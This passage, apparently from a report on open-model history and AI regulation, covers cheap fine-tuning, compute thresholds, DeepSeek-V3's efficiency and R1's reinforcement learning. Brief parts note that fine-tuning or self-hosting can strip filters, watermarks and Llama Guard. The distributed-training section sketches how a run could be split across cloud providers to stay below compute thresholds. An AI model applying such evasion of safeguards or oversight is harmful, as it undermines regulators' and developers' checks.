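3. They gave some of these pairs as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, and prompted it to produce more. This gave them 52,000 different instructions with answers, for less than $500, or about 1 cent each.
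4. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the 52,000 examples. This took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100.

The Stanford team could build a chat model for less than $600 because two companies had already paid for the expensive parts. Meta had developed LLaMA, and OpenAI had developed the model that wrote the examples. The total also leaves out the researchers' time.

Five student members of the team compared Alpaca's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The tasks were everyday ones, such as writing emails and social media posts, for which a fluent answer is often good enough. The researchers warned that the evaluation was limited and that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

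Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because of Meta's licence and OpenAI's terms, which prohibited customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. They published the data and the training recipe, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. They thought that publishing the recipe had already shown what was possible, and that the recipe was so simple that the data and code added little further risk.

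They also ran a public demonstration with a filter for harmful content and a watermark, a statistical pattern that helps others identify the text as the model's output. They acknowledged that people who trained their own version could avoid both. They later closed the demonstration because of hosting costs and weaknesses in the filter, but this did not affect anyone following the published recipe.

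OpenAI launched GPT-4 in the same week. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring* noted that the company disclosed nothing about the model's size, hardware, data or training method. Withholding these details makes a model harder to reproduce from scratch, but the Alpaca method requires only the model's answers.

### Vicuna

At the end of March, a team from five universities released a chat model based on LLaMA 13B. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how they fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The conversations included follow-up questions and longer exchanges, and the team raised the maximum length of a training passage from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048. Training took a day on eight A100 GPUs and cost about $300. The team saved money by renting spare cloud capacity, which is cheaper because the provider can take it back at short notice.

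The Vicuna team collected this data by copying conversations that OpenAI's users had already made public, so it did not need to send OpenAI any requests. A company that hosts a model may notice a customer generating 52,000 training examples, but it is much less likely to notice this kind of copying.

To evaluate Vicuna, the team had GPT-4 generate questions in eight categories, selected ten from each, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers out of 10. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, a result the team called "non-scientific". GPT-4 was poor at judging answers to coding and mathematics questions. It also scored generously, giving untuned LLaMA 13B 513 out of 800 points, compared with 693 for ChatGPT in a separate comparison. A model could therefore score close to ChatGPT without being nearly as capable.

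### Fine-tuning on one graphics card

Alpaca needed eight data-centre GPUs because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. This takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 107 gigabytes for LLaMA 7B, before the model processes any text. Two techniques reduced the memory needed enough to fit on a single GPU.

The first was low-rank adaptation, from *LoRA* (2021). Most of a language model's parameters belong to large grids of numbers, or matrices. With LoRA, a developer leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input x, the layer then computes:

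Wx + BAx

(In practice, the software also multiplies the second term by a constant.) The developer chooses the rank r, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the number of parameters to train for each matrix is:

r × (number of inputs + number of outputs)

In LLaMA 7B, a typical matrix has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so it holds 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 8, the adapter for that matrix has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, which is 256 times fewer. If the developer adapts two of these matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, there are about 4.2 million trainable parameters, or 0.06% of the model. At two bytes each, they fit in a file of about 8 megabytes, which people can share separately from the model's weights.

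This works if the change a new task requires is simple enough for two thin matrices to represent. The LoRA paper reported that the method matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on several models, including GPT-3. For GPT-3, it cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold but GPU memory only threefold, because the original weights still had to be in memory.

Quantisation shrinks those remaining weights by storing each one less precisely. *QLoRA* (Dettmers and Pagnoni, 2023) stored the frozen weights in 4 bits instead of 16 and trained only the adapters. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the method spaces them to suit the bell-shaped distribution that weights usually follow. For the largest LLaMA model, this reduces the weights from 130 gigabytes to 33, which leaves room for training on a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. Full fine-tuning would need more than 1,000 gigabytes.

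Dettmers and Pagnoni fine-tuned their best chat model, Guanaco, on one GPU in 24 hours. They reported that it reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on the Vicuna benchmark, but the benchmark is a poor measure of how close the two models were. The memory savings are easier to trust. *FinLoRA* (2024) reports measurements for a later model, Llama 3 8B. Adapter training took 30.9 gigabytes of memory with 16-bit weights, 11.4 with 8-bit weights and 8.3 with 4-bit weights.

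Hobbyists and students adopted these techniques quickly. In March 2023 Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, published Alpaca-LoRA, which applied low-rank adapters to the Alpaca recipe. According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the finished model could run on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that sold for $55. Most of that spring's chat models are now obsolete, but researchers still train models with low-rank adapters. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (September 2026), for example, uses them in biology.

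### The Google memo and the imitation study

In May 2023, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked internal Google document under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Fortune (2023) identified the document's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and reported that it had circulated inside Google in early April.

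Sernau argued that people outside Google were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. They could keep improving a model by adding cheap adapters, without paying to pretrain it again. He expected small models with many contributors to overtake large models that were updated slowly. He also thought controlling access achieved little, since anyone who wanted to misuse a language model could choose an unrestricted one. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models. Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with the document, which was one employee's opinion.

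Part of Sernau's evidence was Koala, a chat model from the University of California, Berkeley. In more than half of comparisons, people either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), the researchers who built Koala and one colleague examined whether such ratings showed that a model was about as good as ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, varying the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The data came mainly from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT answers, and from chat servers with ChatGPT bots.

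About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, the imitation models did no better than the base models they came from, and sometimes worse. More imitation data improved scores little, while larger base models raised them steadily.

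The researchers also tried a narrower form of imitation. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark, and trained LLaMA on only these. ChatGPT scored 31 on the benchmark.

| Score on Natural Questions | Base model | After training on varied ChatGPT conversations | After training on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
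| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training LLaMA 13B to imitate ChatGPT on questions similar to those in the test closed 7 of the 11 points between the two models, while training it on varied conversations widened the gap. Imitation could therefore transfer a specific skill cheaply, but it did not make a weak model generally capable.

The crowd workers seem to have responded to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, untuned LLaMA did the same 13% of the time. The model with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% agreement between two separate answers from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before imitation training and 98% afterwards. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors in a confident, well-organised answer. The imitation models also copied ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text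 than their base models did.

These findings apply to small base models and simple imitation. Gudibande and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters and used only supervised fine-tuning. They also noted that ChatGPT might have been trained on some of the test questions, which would exaggerate its lead.

Sernau was right about the cost of post-training, but the evidence did not support his claim that the best small models were already nearly indistinguishable from ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the open-source community should build better base models, and better base models are largely why the gap they had measured lost its importance. By 2026, Cursor could build a commercial coding model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Gudibande and colleagues also concluded that if two groups have equally capable base models, one can easily copy the behaviour of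 the other's finished model without paying people to write training examples. This has become more relevant as open base models have improved.

### Many could post-train, few could pretrain

The 2023 figures show how far the costs of the two kinds of training had diverged. The GPU-hours are only roughly comparable because the projects used different hardware and settings.

| Model | Starting point | Training data | GPU time |
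|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Random weights | 1 trillion tokens | 82,000 hours |
| LLaMA 65B | Random weights | 1.4 trillion tokens | About 1 million hours |
| Alpaca 7B | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 examples | 24 hours |
| Vicuna 13B | LLaMA 13B | 70,000 conversations | About 190 hours |
| Guanaco 65B | LLaMA 65B | A small fine-tuning dataset | 24 hours |

At $4 per GPU-hour, close to what the Stanford team paid, pretraining would have cost about $330,000 for LLaMA 7B and about $4 million for the largest LLaMA model, while fine-tuning either one cost less than about $1,000.

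No one has an exact count of the people who took advantage of this. *S-LoRA* (2023) put the number of adapters made by late that year in the hundreds of thousands, including those for image generators. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for running and adapting models on one's own hardware. It found comments from 61,408 people between 10 March 2023, a week after the leak, and January 2025. Many of them probably never trained a model. Members valued privacy, reliability and the freedom to experiment, and some wanted models that would not refuse their requests. For comparison, Cottier had expected only about 20 more developers to train a GPT-3-like model from scratch by August 2024.

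An authority could realistically have known about a training run the size of LLaMA's, which occupied more than 2,000 data-centre GPUs for three weeks. It had little chance of noticing Alpaca's, which looked like any other small cloud computing job, or an adapter that somebody trained at home. Testing LLaMA before its release would not have covered these later versions, since fine-tuning can add skills or remove safeguards. But almost all of the early projects started from Meta's weights, and the last chance to test or withhold the model they depended on was before Meta sent those weights to outside researchers.

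## 2023 to 2024: compute thresholds and the arrival of cheaper large models

In 2023 and 2024, the United States and the European Union wrote their first rules for the most capable models, and both used training compute to decide which models to cover. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, set a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Such thresholds work best if the most capable models also take the most compute to train. Two open-weight models released in 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, tested that assumption.

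### Why governments chose training compute

A regulator that wants a model tested before release has to know about it early, before anyone can measure what it can do. Training compute is one of the few facts available at that stage. A developer can estimate it from the planned number of parameters and training tokens, and needs a similar estimate anyway to book the hardware.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using training compute as the measure. A developer could deliberately do badly on a benchmark to avoid regulation, but if it cuts compute without improving its methods, it gets a weaker model. Cloud companies can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code.

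Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100 GPU. The older A100 GPU performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week at its rated speed, so a run of 10^25 would occupy about 5,300 of them for ten weeks, and real runs are slower. The largest of Meta's 2023 LLaMA models took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, an eighteenth of the EU threshold.

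The main weakness of compute thresholds is that governments care about risk, which compute predicts only indirectly. More compute lowers a model's loss, and a lower loss usually makes the model more capable, though particular abilities can appear suddenly. More capable models can do more harm, but how much depends on who uses them and how well society can defend itself. Each link is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They were responding partly to the researcher Sara Hooker, who had questioned whether compute tracks risk at all and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete.

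### The US and EU thresholds

As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported training a model above the US threshold of 10^26 operations. The order targeted the next generation of models, whose abilities would be the hardest to predict. Companies had to notify the government of their training plans, describe how they protected the weights from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

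The EU set its threshold at about the level of the leading models of the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops.

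A recital (an explanatory passage) of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the compute to be counted, but Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that measuring again each time somebody adapted the same base model would be impractical. However, they also cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and suggested that regulators account for this by lowering the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten.

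### Llama 3.1 405B: above the EU threshold, with public weights

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its size as 405 billion parameters and its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate is:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure Meta reported. It is almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model and nearly four times the EU threshold, but only 38% of the US threshold. Meta used more than 16,000 H100 GPUs. It chose a dense architecture, which uses every parameter to process every token, because this made training more stable.

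In Meta's own comparison, the model was roughly level with the best closed models. It scored 87.3 on the MMLU test of general knowledge, against 85.1 for a version of GPT-4, 89.1 for the newer GPT-4o and 89.9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was further behind on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 51.1 and Claude scored 59.4.

A threshold could have helped here because Meta is a large company that plans its training runs months ahead. An authority could have learned of this one and asked for tests before the release. The duties in the AI Act would have achieved less after the release. Protecting weights from theft matters little once the developer has published them, and Meta would not necessarily hear about an incident on somebody else's machine. Meta also published Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs for harmful content, but anyone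 running the weights could leave it out.

Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) acknowledged that the average developer would find the 405-billion-parameter model hard to use. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Meta reduced the weights to 8 bits so that they would fit on one server. It also changed its licence to let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models. A company that could not afford to run the largest model for its customers could therefore distil it into a smaller one.

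### DeepSeek-V3: similar results below the threshold

Five months later, in December 2024, DeepSeek published the weights of a model that took less than a tenth as much compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives:

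6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek compared the base versions of the two models, before any post-training, using its own testing software.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
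| Compute relative to the EU threshold | 3.8 times | 0.33 times |
| Error in predicting text from the Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.9 | 65.2 |

The models predicted ordinary text about equally well, while DeepSeek-V3 was clearly better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had increased the share of both in its training data, so architecture alone may not explain those results. DeepSeek also ran the tests itself. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as a model well above the EU compute threshold, despite being well below it.

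#### Mixture of experts

Most of the reduction in compute came from the mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary model, each layer contains a large block of parameters that processes every token. DeepSeek-V3 replaces that block, in all but the first three of its 61 layers, with 257 smaller blocks called experts. One expert processes every token. A small component called a router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. The model can store what it has learned in 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. If it had used every parameter for every token, training would have taken 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold.

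Such models are harder to train than dense ones. A router may keep selecting the same few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and the GPUs that hold them idle. To prevent this, developers had usually added a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustment that affects only whether the router selects it. After each training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

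Experts are also spread across different servers, so the GPUs constantly exchange data. This would have taken about as long as the computation itself. To reduce the delay, DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and wrote software that let the GPUs process one batch of text while exchanging data for another.

#### Compressed attention memory

To write each new token, a model looks up stored information about all the earlier ones. In a conventional design with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, each of 128 attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another) would store two lists of 128 numbers for every token. That makes 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position, and works out the rest from them, which takes 57 times less memory. This helps mainly when people use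 the model, because a server can handle longer texts or more users at once.

#### 8-bit arithmetic

Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. Software normally scales a whole table of numbers to fit that range, so one unusually large number leaves too few values to tell the others apart. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affected only its own group. It also used higher precision for adding up results and for sensitive parts of the model, including the router. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

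Mixture of experts reduces the number of operations needed to train a model, so it can bring the model below a compute threshold. Faster arithmetic and better scheduling leave the number of operations unchanged but make each one cheaper, so more organisations can afford a training run of any given size.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or a little under two months. Training on longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

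The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, methods and data. The figure is a rental price for computing, so it also leaves out salaries and is much less than the cost of buying the GPUs. Cottier's study of GPT-3 assumed that a whole project uses two to five times as much computing as the final run. On that assumption, computing for the whole DeepSeek-V3 project would have cost $11 million to $28 million. The total could be higher, because the design builds on earlier work, including DeepSeek-V2, which already used the compressed attention memory and DeepSeek's version of the expert layers.

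DeepSeek's figure for the final run itself is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict that such a model would need about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate was lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper computing. It concluded that DeepSeek's design was still subject to the known scaling laws. The implied speed is also plausible, since dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the GPU time used for pretraining gives about 3.4 × 10^14 per second for each GPU, slightly more than the rated maximum of the older A100.

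Few organisations had the experience to design DeepSeek-V3, whatever their budget. But DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed description of its methods, so followers such as Arcee AI could start from that work. For a follower with capable engineers, the $5.6 million cost of the final training run is a better guide to the price of a similar model than DeepSeek's total spending.

### How many models each threshold catches

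By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 were probably below that level but could not rule them out. The 33 models came from 12 developers, including ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI in China and the Saudi oil company Aramco, but not DeepSeek.

Many developers do not disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI estimated some of the missing figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. For Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on benchmark scores would have wrongly placed that model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The method is especially likely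 to overestimate the compute of efficient models, so a regulator needs developers or cloud companies to supply the actual figures.

The number of models counted varies greatly with the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that probably took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, a third of what GPT-3 took. An earlier Epoch AI count confirmed only 81, with another 86 possible. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after the US order lapsed.

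Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its slower and faster scenarios gave 61 and 528 for 2030, so the number is very uncertain. These totals exclude models made by post-training an existing one. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

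A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more developers, including some with little money for compliance. Raising it would keep the number manageable, but better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler recognised both pressures and concluded that it was not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. DeepSeek-V3 made the choice harder, because raising the threshold to reduce a regulator's workload would leave such a model even further below it.

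### Training across many locations

Compute thresholds also assume that somebody can notice a large training run, which is easier when thousands of GPUs sit in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines two ways training could spread beyond a single site. In distributed training, one developer spreads a run over several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many independent contributors supply the GPUs, ideally with nobody in charge.

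Distributed training could help a company avoid regulators' attention if they do not already know about it. The company could split a run into several smaller jobs, each below the threshold, and place them with different cloud providers, so that no single provider would see the whole run. The providers would have to share information with one another to look for the data that the jobs exchange.

Training runs spread across distant sites have become practical because the separate copies of a model no longer need to communicate so often. Ordinary data parallelism requires an exchange after every training step. Newer methods let the copies train separately for many steps before combining their results, which can cut communication about 500-fold. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on GPUs on different continents, the copies synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so an observer watching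 network traffic would have had little to notice.

By mid-2025, decentralised projects had pretrained models of only about 10 billion parameters, and these performed worse than ordinary models of the same size. Training INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

Bandwidth is one reason the models were so small. DeepSeek's servers exchanged data at 50 gigabytes per second, 400 times as fast as a 1-gigabit internet connection. At two bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit connection can send in under three minutes. A 405-billion-parameter model would take nearly two hours. Developers can compress the data or synchronise less often, though this may make training less effective.

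Memory is a further obstacle. These methods require a complete copy of the model at every location. Training a 405-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 6.5 terabytes of memory, which would fill 81 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, far more than a volunteer owns. Splitting one copy between distant contributors would avoid this, but their GPUs would then have to exchange data within every training step. Kryś and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the new methods can be extended to this case.

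Decentralised training also does not reduce the computing needed, and large companies can adopt any improvement it produces. Kryś and colleagues therefore expected the largest companies to stay ahead and controls on chips to remain relevant. A hidden training run at the level of the leading models looked unlikely on the 2025 evidence. A capable model just below a threshold was a more immediate problem, and DeepSeek had trained one in an ordinary data centre.

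### The argument over publishing weights

Compute thresholds do not settle whether a developer should publish a model's weights. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They accepted that open release had been beneficial so far and that 2023 models arguably could not yet pose the most extreme risks, such as helping people make new biological weapons.

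Seger and colleagues based their argument on a difference between models and ordinary software. When a company publishes source code, outsiders find faults, the company fixes them, and most users install the new version. Faults in a language model take longer to understand and are often hard to fix, and anyone who wants to exploit a fault has a reason to keep the old weights. Because fine-tuning can also make a published model more dangerous, Seger and colleagues wanted developers to test what a model could do after fine-tuning before deciding to publish it. They suggested staged release, or special access for researchers and auditors, to keep many of the benefits of openness.

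In early 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools and models. If a model explains how to write a fraudulent email, for example, the added risk depends on the emails criminals already send and the filters that already stop them. They found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison, but they considered the added risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent to be substantial.

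The two positions are compatible in principle, because a model that makes it much easier to build a weapon has a high marginal risk. They differ in what to do when evidence is lacking. People who give more weight to the permanence of a release will want the developer to show that the model is safe before releasing it, while those who give more weight to the known benefits will want evidence of harm before restricting it.

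Marginal risk also depends on what others have already released. Because Llama 3.1 405B was already public, DeepSeek-V3's marginal risk was only the risk it added beyond that model. Each release in a long series could add little risk, but together they could still make dangerous abilities widely available. An authority using a marginal-risk test would have to assess the trend as well as each new model.

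The US Commerce Department took a position closer to Kapoor's. In a July 2024 report that Biden's order had called for, it concluded that there was not enough evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

California's legislature went further in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut down the copies under their control. The bill also covered large-scale fine-tuning of such models by other companies. Opponents feared that it would discourage developers from publishing weights, since they could be held responsible for what others did with them.

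Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, though a general model, supported his point that size and cost are unreliable guides to risk. Neither it nor Llama 3.1 405B would have met the bill's compute threshold.

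### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler had a good answer to this objection. They wanted to use a compute threshold only to decide which models deserved a closer look, and then use evaluations to determine how dangerous those models were and which safeguards they needed. Other laws work similarly. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires extra risk assessments of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, though a smaller platform can also do harm.

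The alternatives are harder to use at that early stage. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists. The number of users is known only after release. "Effective compute" adjusts the number of operations for how efficient the methods are. It would have brought DeepSeek-V3 closer to the threshold, but regulators have no simple way to measure it.

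A compute threshold that misses later, more efficient models can still give useful warning if it catches the first model to reach a given level of ability. Llama 3.1 405B was above the EU threshold and came out five months before DeepSeek-V3. By testing Llama thoroughly, an authority would have learned roughly what a model of that ability could do, and it could have used the time to prepare for cheaper ones. It would still have had no control over DeepSeek's release. For that, the Commission would have had to use its power to designate a model below the threshold, which requires it to know about the model in time.

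The filter also depends on pretraining remaining the main source of a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler expected any change to be gradual and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took only 0.2% of the reported GPU-hours, yet it noticeably improved the model's reasoning by using examples from an early version of R1, another DeepSeek model. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and other organisations soon began training their own reasoning models.

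## 2025: how the training of reasoning models spread

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. o1 works through intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in which it can check a result or start again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* attributes this ability to a large-scale reinforcement-learning algorithm and reports that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training data or the size of the model. It also showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, so competitors could not simply collect o1's reasoning and train on it. *o1 a technical primer* had to reconstruct the likely method from the few remarks in the announcement.

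Four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, under a permissive licence, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and o1 scored 79.2%. On the 2025 contest, whose questions came out after R1's training, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%.

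In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper, with details of the data and cost. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). Another reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said in Scientific American that it is very hard to judge the risks of such systems if developers do not share much of the process (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

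### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a loop with five steps:

1. The software selects 32 questions that have checkable answers.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question. An attempt can run to 32,768 tokens, and DeepSeek later doubled this limit.
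3. A program scores every attempt. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the correct one. For programming, it runs the code on a set of tests. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer.
4. The software compares each attempt's score with the scores of the other attempts at the same question.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

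DeepSeek repeated this loop 10,400 times, so the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had not given it worked solutions at this stage or told it how to reason, but its answers grew longer and it checked its own work more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists the questions DeepSeek used for its reasoning training, including 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. The method's main limit is that it works best where a program can check the answers.

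### The group-relative rule

The fourth step uses a rule called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It gives each attempt a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantages are then:

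correct answers: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training makes the tokens of the two correct answers more probable and those of the six wrong answers less probable. A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. If all eight were correct or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The training questions therefore have to be ones the model answers correctly only some of the time.

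Two further terms keep the training stable. One limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, and the other adds a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps so that the model could keep changing over a long run.

The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also needs a value model. This network is usually about as large as the model in training, and it predicts from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished one will earn. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this reduces the sets of weights in memory from three to two, leaving the model in training and the reference copy.

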